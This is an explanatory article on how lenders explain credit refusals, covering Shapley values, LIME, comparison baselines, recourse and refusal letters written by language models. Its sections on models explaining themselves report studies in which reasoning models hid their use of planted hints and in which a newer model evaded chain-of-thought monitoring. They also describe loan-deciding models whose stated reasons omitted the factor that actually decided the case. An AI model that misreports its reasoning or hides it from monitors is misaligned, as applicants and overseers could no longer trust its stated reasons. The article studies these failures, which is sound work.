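An applicant who learned only that utilisation had lowered her score by 20 points could not tell which rule applied to her. Removing one factor at a time and recording the change would distinguish the rules, but the changes would not add up to the total points lost. They would sum to 80 points under one rule and zero under the other. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) prove a similar result in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*. The amounts of information that each part of a credit record adds about default can sum to more or less than the information in the whole record.

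The choice of baseline also matters more when features interact. Suppose the model applies the penalty only when both problems are present, and the lender compares the applicant with someone who also has high utilisation but a long history. Utilisation is the same in both records, so history gets all 40 points. If half the comparison group looks like this person and half has neither problem, history gets 30 points and utilisation 10. The lender therefore needs to know which problems occur together in the comparison group, whereas for a scorecard it needs only the group's average points.

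### Correlated and grouped factors

A Shapley calculation also needs values for the factors it has not yet set to the applicant's own values. Nair and colleagues take them from another applicant's record. The original version of SHAP instead averages the model's output over the values those factors have among people who match the applicant on the factors already set. Some approximations draw the missing values independently of the factors already set. These versions can give different answers for the same applicant and model.

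Averaging over similar people can give a share to a factor that the model ignores. Suppose the lender's input file contains income but the model gives it no weight. If people with low incomes usually have high utilisation, learning that the applicant's income is low reduces her expected score, and the calculation attributes part of that change to income. If income and utilisation always moved together, income would get half of utilisation's share. The lender could then give her the false reason that her income was too low.

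Sudjianto and Burakov observed a related effect in a simulation where they knew the formula for each person's risk of default. They divided the information in each record among six groups of factors, averaging over similar people. When they removed the direct effect of instalment debt from the formula, the average share assigned to instalment debt among declined applicants fell only from 0.129 to 0.116, because people with large instalment debts also tended to have other signs of financial stress. Such a result can describe sensibly who defaults without accurately showing what the formula used.

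The way a lender groups its inputs can also change the ranking. Compared with applicants who barely passed, the applicant was 23 points short on recent applications and 20 short on length of history. If the lender had scored recent applications as two inputs, bureau inquiries and newly opened accounts, she might have been 12 points short on one and 11 on the other. Length of history would then rank first, even though her record and total score were the same.

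Grouping inputs has a drawback too. Sudjianto and Burakov treat the card limit, balance and utilisation as one group, because replacing one without the others would create a record that no applicant could have. But a lender cannot tell from a large share for the whole group whether to write "high utilisation", "high balance" or "low limit" in the notice. On a complex model, separate Shapley values for the three inputs would not generally add up to the group's value.

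### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's record and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum of the inputs, to the results, giving more influence to the copies that most resemble the original. The weights on the inputs are the explanation. They describe how the score responds to small changes in the applicant's record, whereas Shapley values divide the difference between her score and a baseline score among the inputs.

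The difference shows up with the 40-point penalty for having both problems. Suppose the penalty applies when utilisation is at least 50% and the history is shorter than three years, and the applicant has 90% utilisation and a one-year history. If all the altered copies stay close to her record, they all incur the penalty. LIME's fitted model then gives neither factor any weight for it, even though the penalty may have decided the case. If the software makes larger alterations, some copies escape the penalty and the factors receive weight, so the reasons depend on a technical setting.

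On similar grounds, Nair and colleagues reject LIME for explaining refusals. They argue that it will not work when the declined applicant and the approved one are far apart and a simple linear model fits poorly between them. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) adds that a LIME explanation describes the simple model and may not be faithful to the original, so users also need to know how closely the two models match near the applicant. This is hard to establish. The usual tests of faithfulness remove the inputs ranked as important and check how much the output changes, and the same work considers these tests severely limited.

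### Tests on credit data

The non-profit FinRegLab (2022) tested explanation tools from seven technology companies, along with several open-source tools, on credit models. Some could identify the factors that drove a model's behaviour, but none performed best on every task. It also warned users to interpret the results carefully because many of the models' inputs were correlated.

FinRegLab built the models for the study and compared the tools, partly to see whether they produced consistent results for the same question about the same model. According to *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, a paper from the project, the main report also assessed fidelity and usability, including for notices to refused applicants. Consistency is useful to a lender choosing a supplier, but it is weak evidence of accuracy, because two tools that treat correlated inputs in the same questionable way would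 agree. Tools with different baselines could also disagree without either being wrong.

More recent studies have found partial agreement between SHAP and LIME. On a German credit data set, *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) found that six of LIME's ten most important factors were also in the top ten for the SHAP methods. The SHAP methods all had the same top ten, though two of them gave only seven of those factors the same rank.

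*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) found more overlap in a study of credit risk models, where SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten factors. They agreed much less about the order. The correlation between their rankings of the eight shared factors was 0.43, which corresponds to putting 20 of the 28 possible pairs in the same order. With so few factors, a correlation of this size could easily be due to chance. LIME's top factor, whether the person owned their home, ranked only eleventh under SHAP.

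These rankings cover a model's behaviour across many people, so they don't show how often the two methods would give one applicant different reasons. They do suggest that a lender has better grounds for calling a factor important than for calling it the most important. In the same study, it took eight of the model's 17 inputs to account for 80% of total importance under SHAP. A notice with four reasons would leave out much of what moves such a model's scores, even if all four were correct.

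LIME can also give different explanations for the same person on different runs, because it generates the altered copies at random. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) lists this instability among LIME's drawbacks and cites earlier work, including a 2020 paper by Slack and colleagues, on how much several kinds of explanation can vary. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), LIME's results for a single case varied between runs 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's. In the same study, grouping people's ages into bands changed the order of LIME's factors less than rerunning LIME did.

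The German credit study, by contrast, rated LIME the most stable of the methods it compared. The two results need not conflict, since the studies measured different things. In the experiment with age bands, SHAP's figure for age tended to change more when the model's output changed more (a correlation of 0.42 to 0.76), while LIME's hardly followed the output at all (about 0.10). An explanation that stays the same when the decision changes would be of little use to the applicant. The age-band study suggests that LIME's apparent robustness may come from how it makes its estimates, in which case a lender should not rely on that robustness.

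### The effect of the comparison group

Sudjianto and Burakov measured how much the choice of baseline matters for a boosted-tree model. In each of five runs, they generated 300,000 credit records, trained a model to predict default, and set it to decline the riskiest 20%. They then compared each of 400 declined applicants with 50 people who had narrowly passed. They first drew the 50 at random from everyone near the pass mark, then chose the 50 whose records the model's trees had sorted most similarly to the applicant's.

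Switching between these comparison groups changed the leading reason for 32% of the declined applicants. Both groups consisted of people who had barely passed, so this disagreement arose within just one of the commentary's two methods. Errors in the model had a much smaller effect. With the comparison group held fixed, the trained model and the true risk formula gave the same leading reason for 93.2% of the declined applicants.

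Sudjianto and Burakov compared one applicant with two groups of people who passed, one random and one more similar to him. He had a serious and recent missed payment and was using 53% of a card limit of about $30,800. In both comparisons, the gap in the natural logarithm of the odds of default was about 1.76, which means that his odds were nearly six times theirs. Compared with the random group, past delinquency contributed 1.87, more than the whole gap, because other factors counted in his favour. His card debt contributed almost nothing, since the average utilisation in that group was also 53%. Everyone in the more similar group had missed a payment, but their average utilisation was only 27%. Compared with that group, card debt contributed the most, 1.14, and delinquency contributed only 0.61.

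The paper uses this case because it showed the largest shift of its kind, so most changes were smaller. The 32% figure also comes from an invented population whose factors were deliberately made to interact, and it could be higher or lower at a real lender.

The same applicant shows how a correct reason can mislead. His oldest account was more than 24 years old, but compared with the random group, the age of his credit file was the second most important factor counting against him. This was because a long history slightly raised the risk for people with high utilisation in this simulation. If his notice listed only "length of credit history", he would assume the lender thought his history was too short, and might look for a missing account.

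### Manipulation

Lenders may have reasons to prefer some explanations to others. A lender that fears a discrimination claim would rather write "card utilisation" than name a factor that looks like a stand-in for race. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite 2020 work by Lakkaraju and Bastani on how people can manipulate complex models to produce misleading but plausible explanations. They also summarise a 2022 paper in which Bordt and colleagues argue that post hoc explanations do not work in adversarial settings, where the firm giving the explanation and the person receiving it have opposing interests. Bordt and colleagues argue that the methods are ambiguous and open to manipulation, and cannot supply a unique, truthful reason for a decision.

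LIME and Shapley calculations run the model on records that belong to no real person. In principle, a lender could build a model that detects such records and scores them by a harmless rule, but scores real applicants by a different one. The explanation would then describe the harmless rule. A supervisor could discover this by testing the model on real records, but an applicant who has only a list of three factors could not.

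A lender could also hide a factor without tampering with the model. Suppose a lender scored applicants on the loan default rate at the institution they had attended, as Earnest allegedly did, and compared each refused applicant only with successful applicants from the same institution. The default rate would be the same for all of them, so its Shapley value would be zero and it would never appear in a notice, even though every calculation was correct. The lender could defend this choice by saying that it compared similar applicants, which is roughly the appeal of the more similar group in Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation.

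### Fixing and declaring the baseline

One reply to these findings is that much of the disagreement is harmless. "Compared with all applicants, you did worst on utilisation" and "compared with people who barely passed, you did worst on recent applications" are both true of the invented applicant, but they answer different questions. On this view, an explanation is sound as long as the lender sets the baseline in advance and declares it. Nair and colleagues write that their method works with any reference point, though they leave the lender to choose one on practical grounds.

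The simulation gives this reply some support. With the comparison group fixed, the trained model and the true formula rarely produced different leading reasons. Sudjianto and Burakov also retrained the model with two other software packages, and the leading reason stayed the same for 94% to 97% of applicants. A lender that kept to one comparison group could therefore expect fairly consistent reasons, at least from models as accurate as these.

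For a scorecard the reply is convincing. The lender could write:

> Compared with applicants who narrowly qualified this year, you lost the most points on recent applications for credit (23), followed by length of credit history (20) and card utilisation (10).

The statement is true, and anyone with the scorecard and the averages can check it. The applicant also learns much more from it than from a bare list, because she can see that her card balances were not the main difference between her and people who got the loan. Declaring the baseline could therefore make reasons more usable, but US rules do not require it, so an applicant who gets an ordinary US notice cannot tell which comparison produced the reasons.

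The declaration needs a date as well as a group, because the people in the group can change. Suppose the lender's advertising campaign attracts people who have applied for credit in many places, and the average for recent applications among all applicants falls from 42 points to 28. The invented applicant, with 30 points, would now be above average, so recent applications would no longer appear in her list of reasons. The group can also change when the model does. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, only 78% to 87% of the people who had narrowly passed under the original model still passed under the models built with other software.

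When a model's factors interact, declaring the baseline leaves more questions open. The applicant would not learn from it whether the 40-point penalty required both problems or only one, because the Shapley values are the same in both cases. She also would not learn how the lender had grouped its inputs or filled in missing values. A lender could declare these choices too, but few applicants could judge them. She would also need a statement of what would have changed the decision, which is a different kind of explanation.

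A declared baseline can still be a bad one. A lender that compared applicants only with others from the same institution could disclose this and still keep the default rate out of every notice. If the default rate was a principal reason, such a notice would probably violate Regulation B, since either of the commentary's two comparisons could have revealed it. A supervisor could test for this by recalculating a sample of the lender's reasons against everyone near the pass mark and counting how often the leading factor changed.

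## Reasons written by language models

Reason codes and Shapley values have to be put into sentences that a customer or an employee can read. Language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, do this easily. But they can write a specific and polite reason for any decision, including one they had no part in, so good prose is not evidence that a reason is true.

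A lender could have a language model decide an application and explain the decision. Or it could keep its scoring model and use a language model to write refusal letters from the reason codes or summarise cases for reviewers. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) describes institutions experimenting with language models that turn SHAP values and rules into prose for call-centre staff and compliance officers, and warns that the text may be plausible but unfaithful.

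If a scoring model made the decision, a checker can compare the language model's written reasons with the reasons computed from the score. If the language model made the decision itself, there are no computed reasons, so the checker has to experiment on the language model.

### Testing a model that explains itself

Researchers usually test whether a model's explanation is faithful by changing or adding one input and running the model again. If the decision changes, the input affected it, and a faithful explanation should mention that input. The test doesn't require access to the model's internals, but it can only reveal factors that someone thought to vary.

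Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran such a test in 2025 on reasoning models, which write out a "chain of thought" before they answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises the study. The researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice exam questions and added one of six types of hint. When the hint changed the answer, Claude's chain of thought acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. When training by reward made a model exploit hints more often, its chain of thought acknowledged this less than 2% of the time. Chains of thought that did not acknowledge the hint were also longer than those that did, so a longer explanation is not necessarily more accurate.

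Young repeated the test with 498 questions on 12 models that anyone can download, including DeepSeek-R1. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, so some models do far better than the 2025 figures suggest. But a keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought and only about 28.6% of the final answers, which are the kind of text a refused applicant would normally see. The rates also depend on how acknowledgements are counted. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

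*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on standard test questions, without artificially planted hints. One sign was that a model changed its argument to justify giving the same answer to two contradictory questions.

A newer model's reasoning can be harder to check than its predecessor's. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra's monitorability is lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Monitorability is how well an observer can detect unwanted behaviour, here by reading the chain of thought. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's technical documentation as calling the drop in monitorability a "substantial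 decrease".

OpenAI's evidence comes largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. It also found Astra less likely than its predecessor to violate safety and security restrictions overall. The findings therefore don't show that Astra would give false reasons for refusing a loan, but they do mean that a lender could not assume that one model's test results apply to its successor.

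### Loan decisions by language models

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) reports paired tests on 2,500 synthetic loan applications, with seven language models acting as loan officers. For each factor, another language model wrote two versions of an application, one that emphasised the factor and one that removed or reduced it. The researchers reported a factor as a hidden influence if approval rates differed significantly between the two versions and the model cited the factor in no more than 30% of the pairs where its decision flipped.

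Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but its stated reasons mentioned religion in only 12.4% of the cases where religion changed the decision. Two applications differed only in one sentence about religious affiliation. The model rejected one on the stated grounds that the applicant's debt-to-income ratio was an insurmountable concern, and approved the other on the grounds that good credit outweighed the same ratio. Either explanation would look sensible on its own, and the ratio was correct in both. Two of Google's Gemma models favoured proficient English and a formal tone by 3.3 to 4.8 percentage points, and their stated reasons mostly omitted these factors too.

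These effects are small. A difference of 3.7 percentage points across 2,500 applications is a net change of about 93 decisions, so for most applicants the model was right not to list religion as a reason. The figures may also be incomplete. When Arcuschin and colleagues secretly instructed a model to favour or penalise certain factors, their method caught 85% of the planted biases. It cannot detect a factor that nobody proposes, and it can miss one when the explanation cites a proxy for it.

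A tester can also supply the information that the stated reason describes as missing. If the reason for a refusal is "no evidence of stable employment", the tester adds the evidence and runs the model again. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tried this with small open models that chose between candidate answers to quiz questions. In one set of tests, adding the missing fact changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence. Among cases where only one of the two additions changed the choice, the missing fact did so 3.57 times as often as the irrelevant sentence. The result did not replicate with a second group of models, or with the original group when they had six options instead of four. The irrelevant sentence also had more effect when added to the rejected candidate's profile than when added to the profile of a candidate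 the model hadn't mentioned. If adding a payslip turned a refusal into an approval, a lender would therefore need to check that an irrelevant document did not have the same effect.

### Stated reasons and attributions

Two studies by overlapping teams compared language models' accounts of their decisions with SHAP values. In one of them, *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) had four small open models predict company bankruptcy, loan repayment and the expiry of financial licences. They also asked each model whether each input would have a positive, negative or neutral effect, and compared its answers with the pattern in its SHAP values. Average agreement ranged from 25% to 57%, and guessing would give 33%. On the loan data, Gemma-2-9B's answers matched the SHAP pattern for about 8 of the 12 numerical inputs. Qwen-2.5-7B's answers matched for about 4, and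 for about 3 when the researchers also asked it to explain them.

*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) found better agreement in three open models, tested on records from the American lender LendingClub. All three wrote that a higher ratio of debt to income makes repayment less likely, and their SHAP values mostly matched this. But for Gemma-2-9B, the SHAP values showed high ratios counting in the borrower's favour. The language models also predicted repayment less accurately than a boosted-tree model. Given one repaid loan and one defaulted loan, the boosted-tree model would rank the repaid one higher 73% of the time, against 61% to 67% for the language models.

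Both comparisons tested statements about an input's general effect, which is easier to get right than the reasons for a particular refusal. The models were small, and larger ones may do better. SHAP values also depend on the baseline and other choices, so some of the disagreement could come from how they were calculated.

### Refusal letters written from reason codes

Rewriting reasons that have already been computed is an easier task for a language model. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, trained two scoring models on LendingClub data and gave three commercial language models the ranked factors behind 500 predictions from each scoring model. Of the 3,000 lists they returned, 2,999 reproduced the ranking exactly. The other list changed "Number of Delinquencies in Past 2 Years" to "Past 2 Months". An applicant who last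 missed a payment 18 months ago would think her bureau file contained an error.

The results were very different when the researchers withheld the ranking. The language models saw the applicant's data, the predicted risk and the loan's outcome, and had to name the four factors out of 24 that mattered most. On average, between 6% and 23% of their choices matched the reference list, compared with about 17% for random choices. With two worked examples in the prompt, the range rose to between 18% and 52%. A lender that asked one of these models to explain a score without giving it the computed reasons would therefore get mostly wrong answers, even though every factor named might be a common reason for refusing credit.

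Geng and colleagues tested ranked lists, but a letter also has to state whether each factor helped or hurt the applicant. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* checked a paragraph that a very small language model wrote from computed attributions. The applicant had asked for $92,000, equal to a year's income, and the scoring model estimated a 94% risk of default. The size of the loan had raised the risk by far the most, but the language model left it out. It attributed the risk to the applicant's age, income and plan to spend the money on a business venture, all of which had slightly lowered the risk. Age was not among the four main factors in the prompt.

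This was a single case, so it gives no error rate. The prompt had told the model to translate the evidence and not to draw its own inferences, which shows that such an instruction is not enough. The study recommends three automatic checks on the finished text:

- Every factor it names was among those supplied.
- It gives the right direction for each factor.
- It includes the most important factor.

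If the text fails these checks, the lender sends a fixed template instead. The checks would have blocked the faulty paragraph, but they cannot fix an uninformative list of factors. In the same study, a past default had little weight of its own because the loan grade already reflected it. A letter that accurately cited "loan grade" would pass without telling the applicant about the default.

Letters can also leave out reasons when fixed rules led to the refusal. Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, had 20 language models explain refusals under rules for public benefits and computer access. In one case, a family could not get public housing because its assets exceeded $100,000 and because it owned a suitable home. The model had both rules and the family's details, but its explanation mentioned only the assets. For refusals like this one, 37% of the explanations that fully stated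 at least one true reason omitted so much that no change to the facts they cited could have reversed the decision. The leading commercial models avoided this in 92% to 99% of cases, and asking for every applicable rule helped weaker models. A lender with several fixed rules should therefore ask the model for every rule that applied, since checking that each stated reason is true would not reveal the missing ones.

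### A letter that names income instead of postcode

Suppose a lender lets a language model decide applications, and it refuses a woman who earns £29,000 and wants to borrow £8,000. It writes:

> Thank you for your application. Unfortunately, we cannot offer you a loan of £8,000 because your annual income of £29,000 does not comfortably support the repayments.

Her income is correct and the argument is reasonable, so neither she nor a reviewer would notice a problem by reading the letter. The lender then runs altered copies of her application through the model:

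| Income | Postcode | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| £29,000 | Hers | Refused |
| £45,000 | Hers | Refused |
| £60,000 | Hers | Refused |
| £29,000 | Across town | Approved |

The model refused her because of her postcode. It would still have refused her if her income had doubled, but it would have approved someone with her actual income who lived across town. The lender could have learned that the letter was wrong by varying only her income, but it needed the paired test on her postcode to learn why the model refused her.

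The lender should run each version several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same input. When the lender changes the postcode, it should also change the street and town to match. Otherwise the model might be reacting to an address that doesn't exist.

If a conventional scoring model had made the decision and the language model had only written the letter, the third automatic check could catch the error without any reruns, because postcode would be at the top of the computed list but missing from the letter. This works only if the lender's choice of comparison group has not kept postcode off the list.

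### Case summaries for fraud staff

Language models can also describe flagged accounts for the staff who review them. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) presents a system for finding money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen money. A boosted-tree model scores each customer on 280 inputs, and a language model turns the ten with the largest SHAP values into a narrative. The prompt includes instructions to cite only those ten and not to speculate. *ChequeMark* (2026), about a system for detecting cheque fraud, prefers a language model to templates because the model can adapt its wording to the fraud pattern.

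Published error rates for such summaries seem to be scarce. In the money-mule system, experts periodically rate the narratives, but their ratings are a weak test of accuracy unless they compare the text with the attributions. The *Accurate Ensembles* paragraph was fluent and correctly described the applicant as high risk, so experts might well have rated it highly.

Summaries can also omit facts that never reached the language model. *A Controlled LLM Workflow for Evidence-Grounded Diagnosis of Risk Score Differences* (2026), which proposes automatic validation of generated fraud explanations, notes that narratives about single predictions may leave out relevant context. Suppose a cardholder tells her bank she will be in Lisbon this week, but the fraud model does not use travel notices. A summary of the model's main factors would accurately report an unusual foreign payment but omit her travel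 notice, the fact most likely to clear her. The summary would still pass the automatic checks because it would match the attributions.

A summary could do similar harm by wrongly describing a fact as missing, such as stating that an account had no earlier payments to a shop when it had several. In Rastogi's quiz experiments, about 32% of the rejections that named a specific missing fact were wrong because the profile contained it. Small models made these errors on unrelated material, so the figure doesn't predict a bank's error rate. But a bank can easily add a check that searches the account history for each fact a summary describes as missing.

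### Loan officers who rationalise

One plausible defence of language models is that human loan officers also rationalise. An officer who distrusts a neighbourhood may write "insufficient income" and sincerely believe it. But the experiments above tested only models, so they cannot show whether officers omit their real reasons more or less often than models do.

*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) distinguishes between predicting a decision, writing a coherent rationale for it, and accurately describing what produced it. The paper is about language models' accounts of human decisions, but the distinction also applies to an officer's account of her own decisions. Her sincerity and a convincing rationale would not show that her account was accurate.

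A fair comparison would give officers and the model the same applications, with postcodes assigned at random. Each officer should see only one version of an application, because she would recognise a second. The researchers would compare approval rates between postcodes. Suppose officers approve 600 of 1,000 applications with one postcode and 540 of the same 1,000 with another. The second postcode caused at least 60 refusals. If only 6 of the 460 written refusals mention it, then at least 54 of the refusals it caused do not.

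The researchers should score the model the same way, although they could run both versions of each application through it. The people who judge the explanations should not know who or what wrote them. The officers also need to be able to state their real reasons. If they had to choose from an incomplete menu, as Earnest's employees allegedly did, the study would measure what the menu left out as well as what the officers left out.

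## Reasons an applicant can act on

The invented applicant's American notice lists card utilisation first, so she might reasonably respond by paying off her cards. That alone would bring her score to 195, short of the pass mark of 200. Full points for recent applications alone would bring it to 170, and the two changes together would bring it to 220.

A principal reason for a denial can be accurate but useless as advice, because improving a factor that lowered the score may not change the decision. For example, if an applicant needs 55 more points and no single factor can add more than 50, improving any one factor will still leave her short.

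### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people what would have changed the outcome rather than explaining how the model works. In their example, a lender tells an applicant that it denied her a loan because her income was £30,000, and that it would have offered her one at £45,000. A counterfactual explanation states which inputs led to a score and what other values of those inputs would have changed it, with everything else unchanged.

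To find one, software keeps the model fixed and searches for the nearest record that gets the desired score. Wachter and colleagues write the search as

min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's record, x′ is an altered record, f gives the model's score and y′ is the score she wants. The distance d measures how far the altered record is from hers. The software raises the weight λ until the altered record scores close enough to y′. The suggested distance divides the change in each input by a measure of how much that input typically varies, then adds up the results. This tends to produce explanations that change only a few inputs.

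The most similar record that would have received a different decision may be one the person could never have. Wachter and colleagues tried their method on a model that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and admission test scores. They looked for the changes that would have given each of five students an average prediction. The three white students needed only a different test score, while the two black students needed a higher test score and to be white. The result for the black students would help them contest the model, but they could not change their race to get a different prediction.

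### The cheapest feasible change

Recourse is a change that the applicant can make. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) gives the example of a homeowner who is refused a loan. Telling him "If your income were $10,000 higher, we would have approved you" helps him see why the lender refused, but an offer to approve him if he extends his mortgage from 10 to 20 years gives him something he can do.

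Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, turn the search for recourse into an optimisation problem:

minimise cost(a; x)
subject to f(x + a) = approval, and a ∈ A(x)

The action a is a list of changes to the record x, and A(x) is the set of all actions open to this person, which excludes impossible changes such as becoming younger or holding half a credit card. Standard software can solve the problem exactly for models that add up weighted inputs, as a scorecard does. In Ustun and colleagues' experiments, the software found the easiest action, or proved that none existed, in less than a tenth of a second. The proof matters because a search that finds no action may have missed one.

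Suppose the invented lender's scorecard has these bands:

| Card utilisation | Points | Applications to other lenders in past 12 months | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% or more | 20 | Three | 30 |
| 50% to under 75% | 35 | Two | 38 |
| 30% to under 50% | 50 | One | 47 |
| 10% to under 30% | 60 | None | 55 |
| Under 10% | 70 | | |

The applicant owes $4,500 on cards with a combined limit of $5,000, so her utilisation is 90%. She applied to other lenders two, five and nine months ago, and each application stops counting after a year. If her points for history and delinquencies stay the same, she has three ways to gain 55 points without doing more than necessary:

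| Utilisation | Applications still counted | She repays | She waits at least | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | Two | Just over $4,000 | 3 months | 203 |
| Under 30% | One | Just over $3,000 | 7 months | 202 |
| Under 50% | None | Just over $2,000 | 10 months | 200 |

The best choice depends on her finances. If she had $4,500 in savings, she could clear her cards and qualify in three months. If she could set aside $450 a month, her quickest route would be to repay $3,150 over seven months (ignoring interest). At $200 a month, she would do best to let all three applications expire, and she would qualify after 11 months. The lender has the scorecard but may know nothing about her savings.

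Ustun and colleagues estimate how hard a change would be from how far it would move the applicant relative to everyone else. One of their measures is the largest percentile move in any single factor, so a score of 0.25 means that the applicant must move at least 25 percentiles on some factor. By default, a percentile counts as equally hard on every factor, though it may take months of saving on one and only waiting on another.

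### Assumptions about the applicant's life

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) argues that advice on what an applicant should change depends on assumptions that often fail outside the model. One is that a person can change one factor without affecting the others. In the paper's example, someone who takes a better-paid job raises his income but resets his length of employment, and may still be refused. If he waits for a raise instead, his income and length of employment both increase, and he may need less extra income than the explanation stated.

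The invented applicant could fall into a similar trap. Suppose she has two cards, each with a limit of $2,500 and a balance of $2,250. She pays one off, and her utilisation falls to 45%. She then closes the empty card to avoid temptation. Her total limit drops to $2,500 and her utilisation returns to 90%, so she gains no points for the $2,250 she paid.

Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats inputs as independent, but reply that this suits a person checking her data for errors and that accurate causal models are very hard to build. The reply is convincing for error checking but weak for advice, where a change's side effects on other inputs decide whether she gets the loan. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) instead simulates a range of results for the same action. In a test on 10,459 applications for home equity credit, it generated 100 possible outcomes for each person.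 A lender with such a range could tell an applicant how likely a change was to work, if the assumptions about cause and effect were sound.

It is also uncertain how hard each change would be for an applicant. Barocas and colleagues point out that a year in a job might be equivalent to $5,000 of income based on one lender's data and $10,000 based on another's, so the two lenders could advise the same person differently. *Follow the Herd* (2026) proposes learning the difficulty of changes from records of how people's circumstances changed over time, and recommending changes similar to those in the records. This should rule out many unrealistic suggestions. But a change that is common among people with savings may be impossible for someone without any, and a lender would intrude on applicants' privacy if it collected enough personal data to tell the difference.

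Lenders set interest rates as well as approving loans, so an applicant who follows good advice about getting approved may still be offered an expensive loan. Qualifying for a lower rate may require different changes. Barocas and colleagues warn that a lender could aim its advice at whichever loan brings it the most profit.

### Changes to the model before she reapplies

The applicant's plan takes between three and 11 months, and the lender may change its model or pass mark in the meantime. If it raised the mark to 210, all three routes in the table would fail. She would still pass, with 212 points, if she got her utilisation under 10% and also waited seven months, but this would take more money or more time. *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (2020) proved a general trade-off between how hard recourse is to carry out and how likely a model update is to invalidate it. *Towards Robust and Reliable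 Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) introduced a method that builds in a safety margin of this kind, but only against the kinds of change its designers specify.

The advice can itself cause the change. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) analyses what happens when refused applicants follow recommendations, reapply, and become part of the data the lender uses to retrain its model. Suppose 5% of borrowers with low utilisation default. Then people who lowered their utilisation on the lender's advice come to make up half the group, and 15% of them default. The group's default rate rises to 10%, and the retrained model awards fewer points for low utilisation, so the next applicant who follows the old advice may still be refused.

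When a lender can make only a fixed number of loans, applicants compete with one another. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues, 2025) therefore models how the applicant pool adapts to recommendations, so that the advice is more likely to remain valid when people reapply.

Wachter and colleagues suggest that a lender could keep using the old model for an applicant it has advised, or promise by contract to approve her if she meets the stated terms within a set period. Either would move the risk of a model change from the applicant to the lender. The lender would sometimes have to lend to someone its newer model rates as too risky, so it would probably want a short deadline and an exception for events such as the loss of a job. A lender that does neither should at least date the advice and warn the applicant that the requirements may change.

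### Gaming by applicants

Lenders worry that applicants who know what to change will raise their scores without becoming more likely to repay. If the invented applicant got her card issuers to double her combined limit to $10,000, her utilisation would fall to 45% and she would gain 30 points, but she would still owe $4,500. Barocas and colleagues treat this gaming as one case of a wider problem, which is that people can usually change a factor in several ways and the lender has only one in mind.

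Some easy ways to change a score reveal faults in the model. Ustun and colleagues generated lists of such changes from public credit data. One suggested change was to have a telephone. Another, for a 28-year-old with no payments 60 to 89 days late, was to make one payment that late. No lender would send that as advice, but a lender that generated such lists before using a model could find and fix the problem.

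Ustun and colleagues propose comparing the easiest action that changes only factors with a causal link to creditworthiness, such as income, with the easiest action that can also change easily manipulated factors. If manipulation is much easier, the lender has a reason to replace the manipulable factor, for instance by scoring total card debt alongside utilisation. The risk of gaming is a poor reason to hide advice about repaying debt, because an applicant who repays debt is doing what the lender wants.

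Lenders have a stronger objection to giving unlimited advice, because outsiders can reconstruct the model if they get enough answers about what would change a score. Ustun and colleagues mention a crowdsourced effort to reconstruct SCHUFA's credit score. Telling each refused applicant one or two ways to get approved would reveal much less than a tool that let anyone try any combination of inputs.

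### Responsiveness scores

Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, measure whether a reason could lead to approval. A factor's responsiveness score is the share of feasible changes to that factor alone that would produce an approval:

μ(j) = Pr( f(x + a) = approval | a ∈ A(j) )

A(j) contains the feasible changes to factor j, along with any effects they have on other factors. In one example, a 24-year-old has three loans and no guarantor. The model would approve her with two loans or none, but not with one. Two of these three changes lead to approval, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Having a guarantor scores 1 because finding one would always lead to approval. Age scores 0 because she cannot change it.

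All four of the invented applicant's factors would score 0, even though she can qualify by changing two of them at once. An applicant whose factors all score 0 therefore either needs to change several together or has no recourse, and the lender has to run a further test to find out which.

Cheon and colleagues trained models on three public sets of credit data and wrote notices for everyone the models refused. Each notice listed the four factors with the highest SHAP or LIME scores. The table gives percentages of refused applicants, with SHAP used for the notices in the last column:

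| Data and model | No recourse | One factor is enough | Two or more needed | Notice lists no responsive factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity, logistic regression | 22.2 | 41.0 | 36.8 | 77.3 |
| Home equity, boosted trees | 53.1 | 25.3 | 21.6 | 82.3 |
| German credit, logistic regression | 7.4 | 74.2 | 18.3 | 100.0 |
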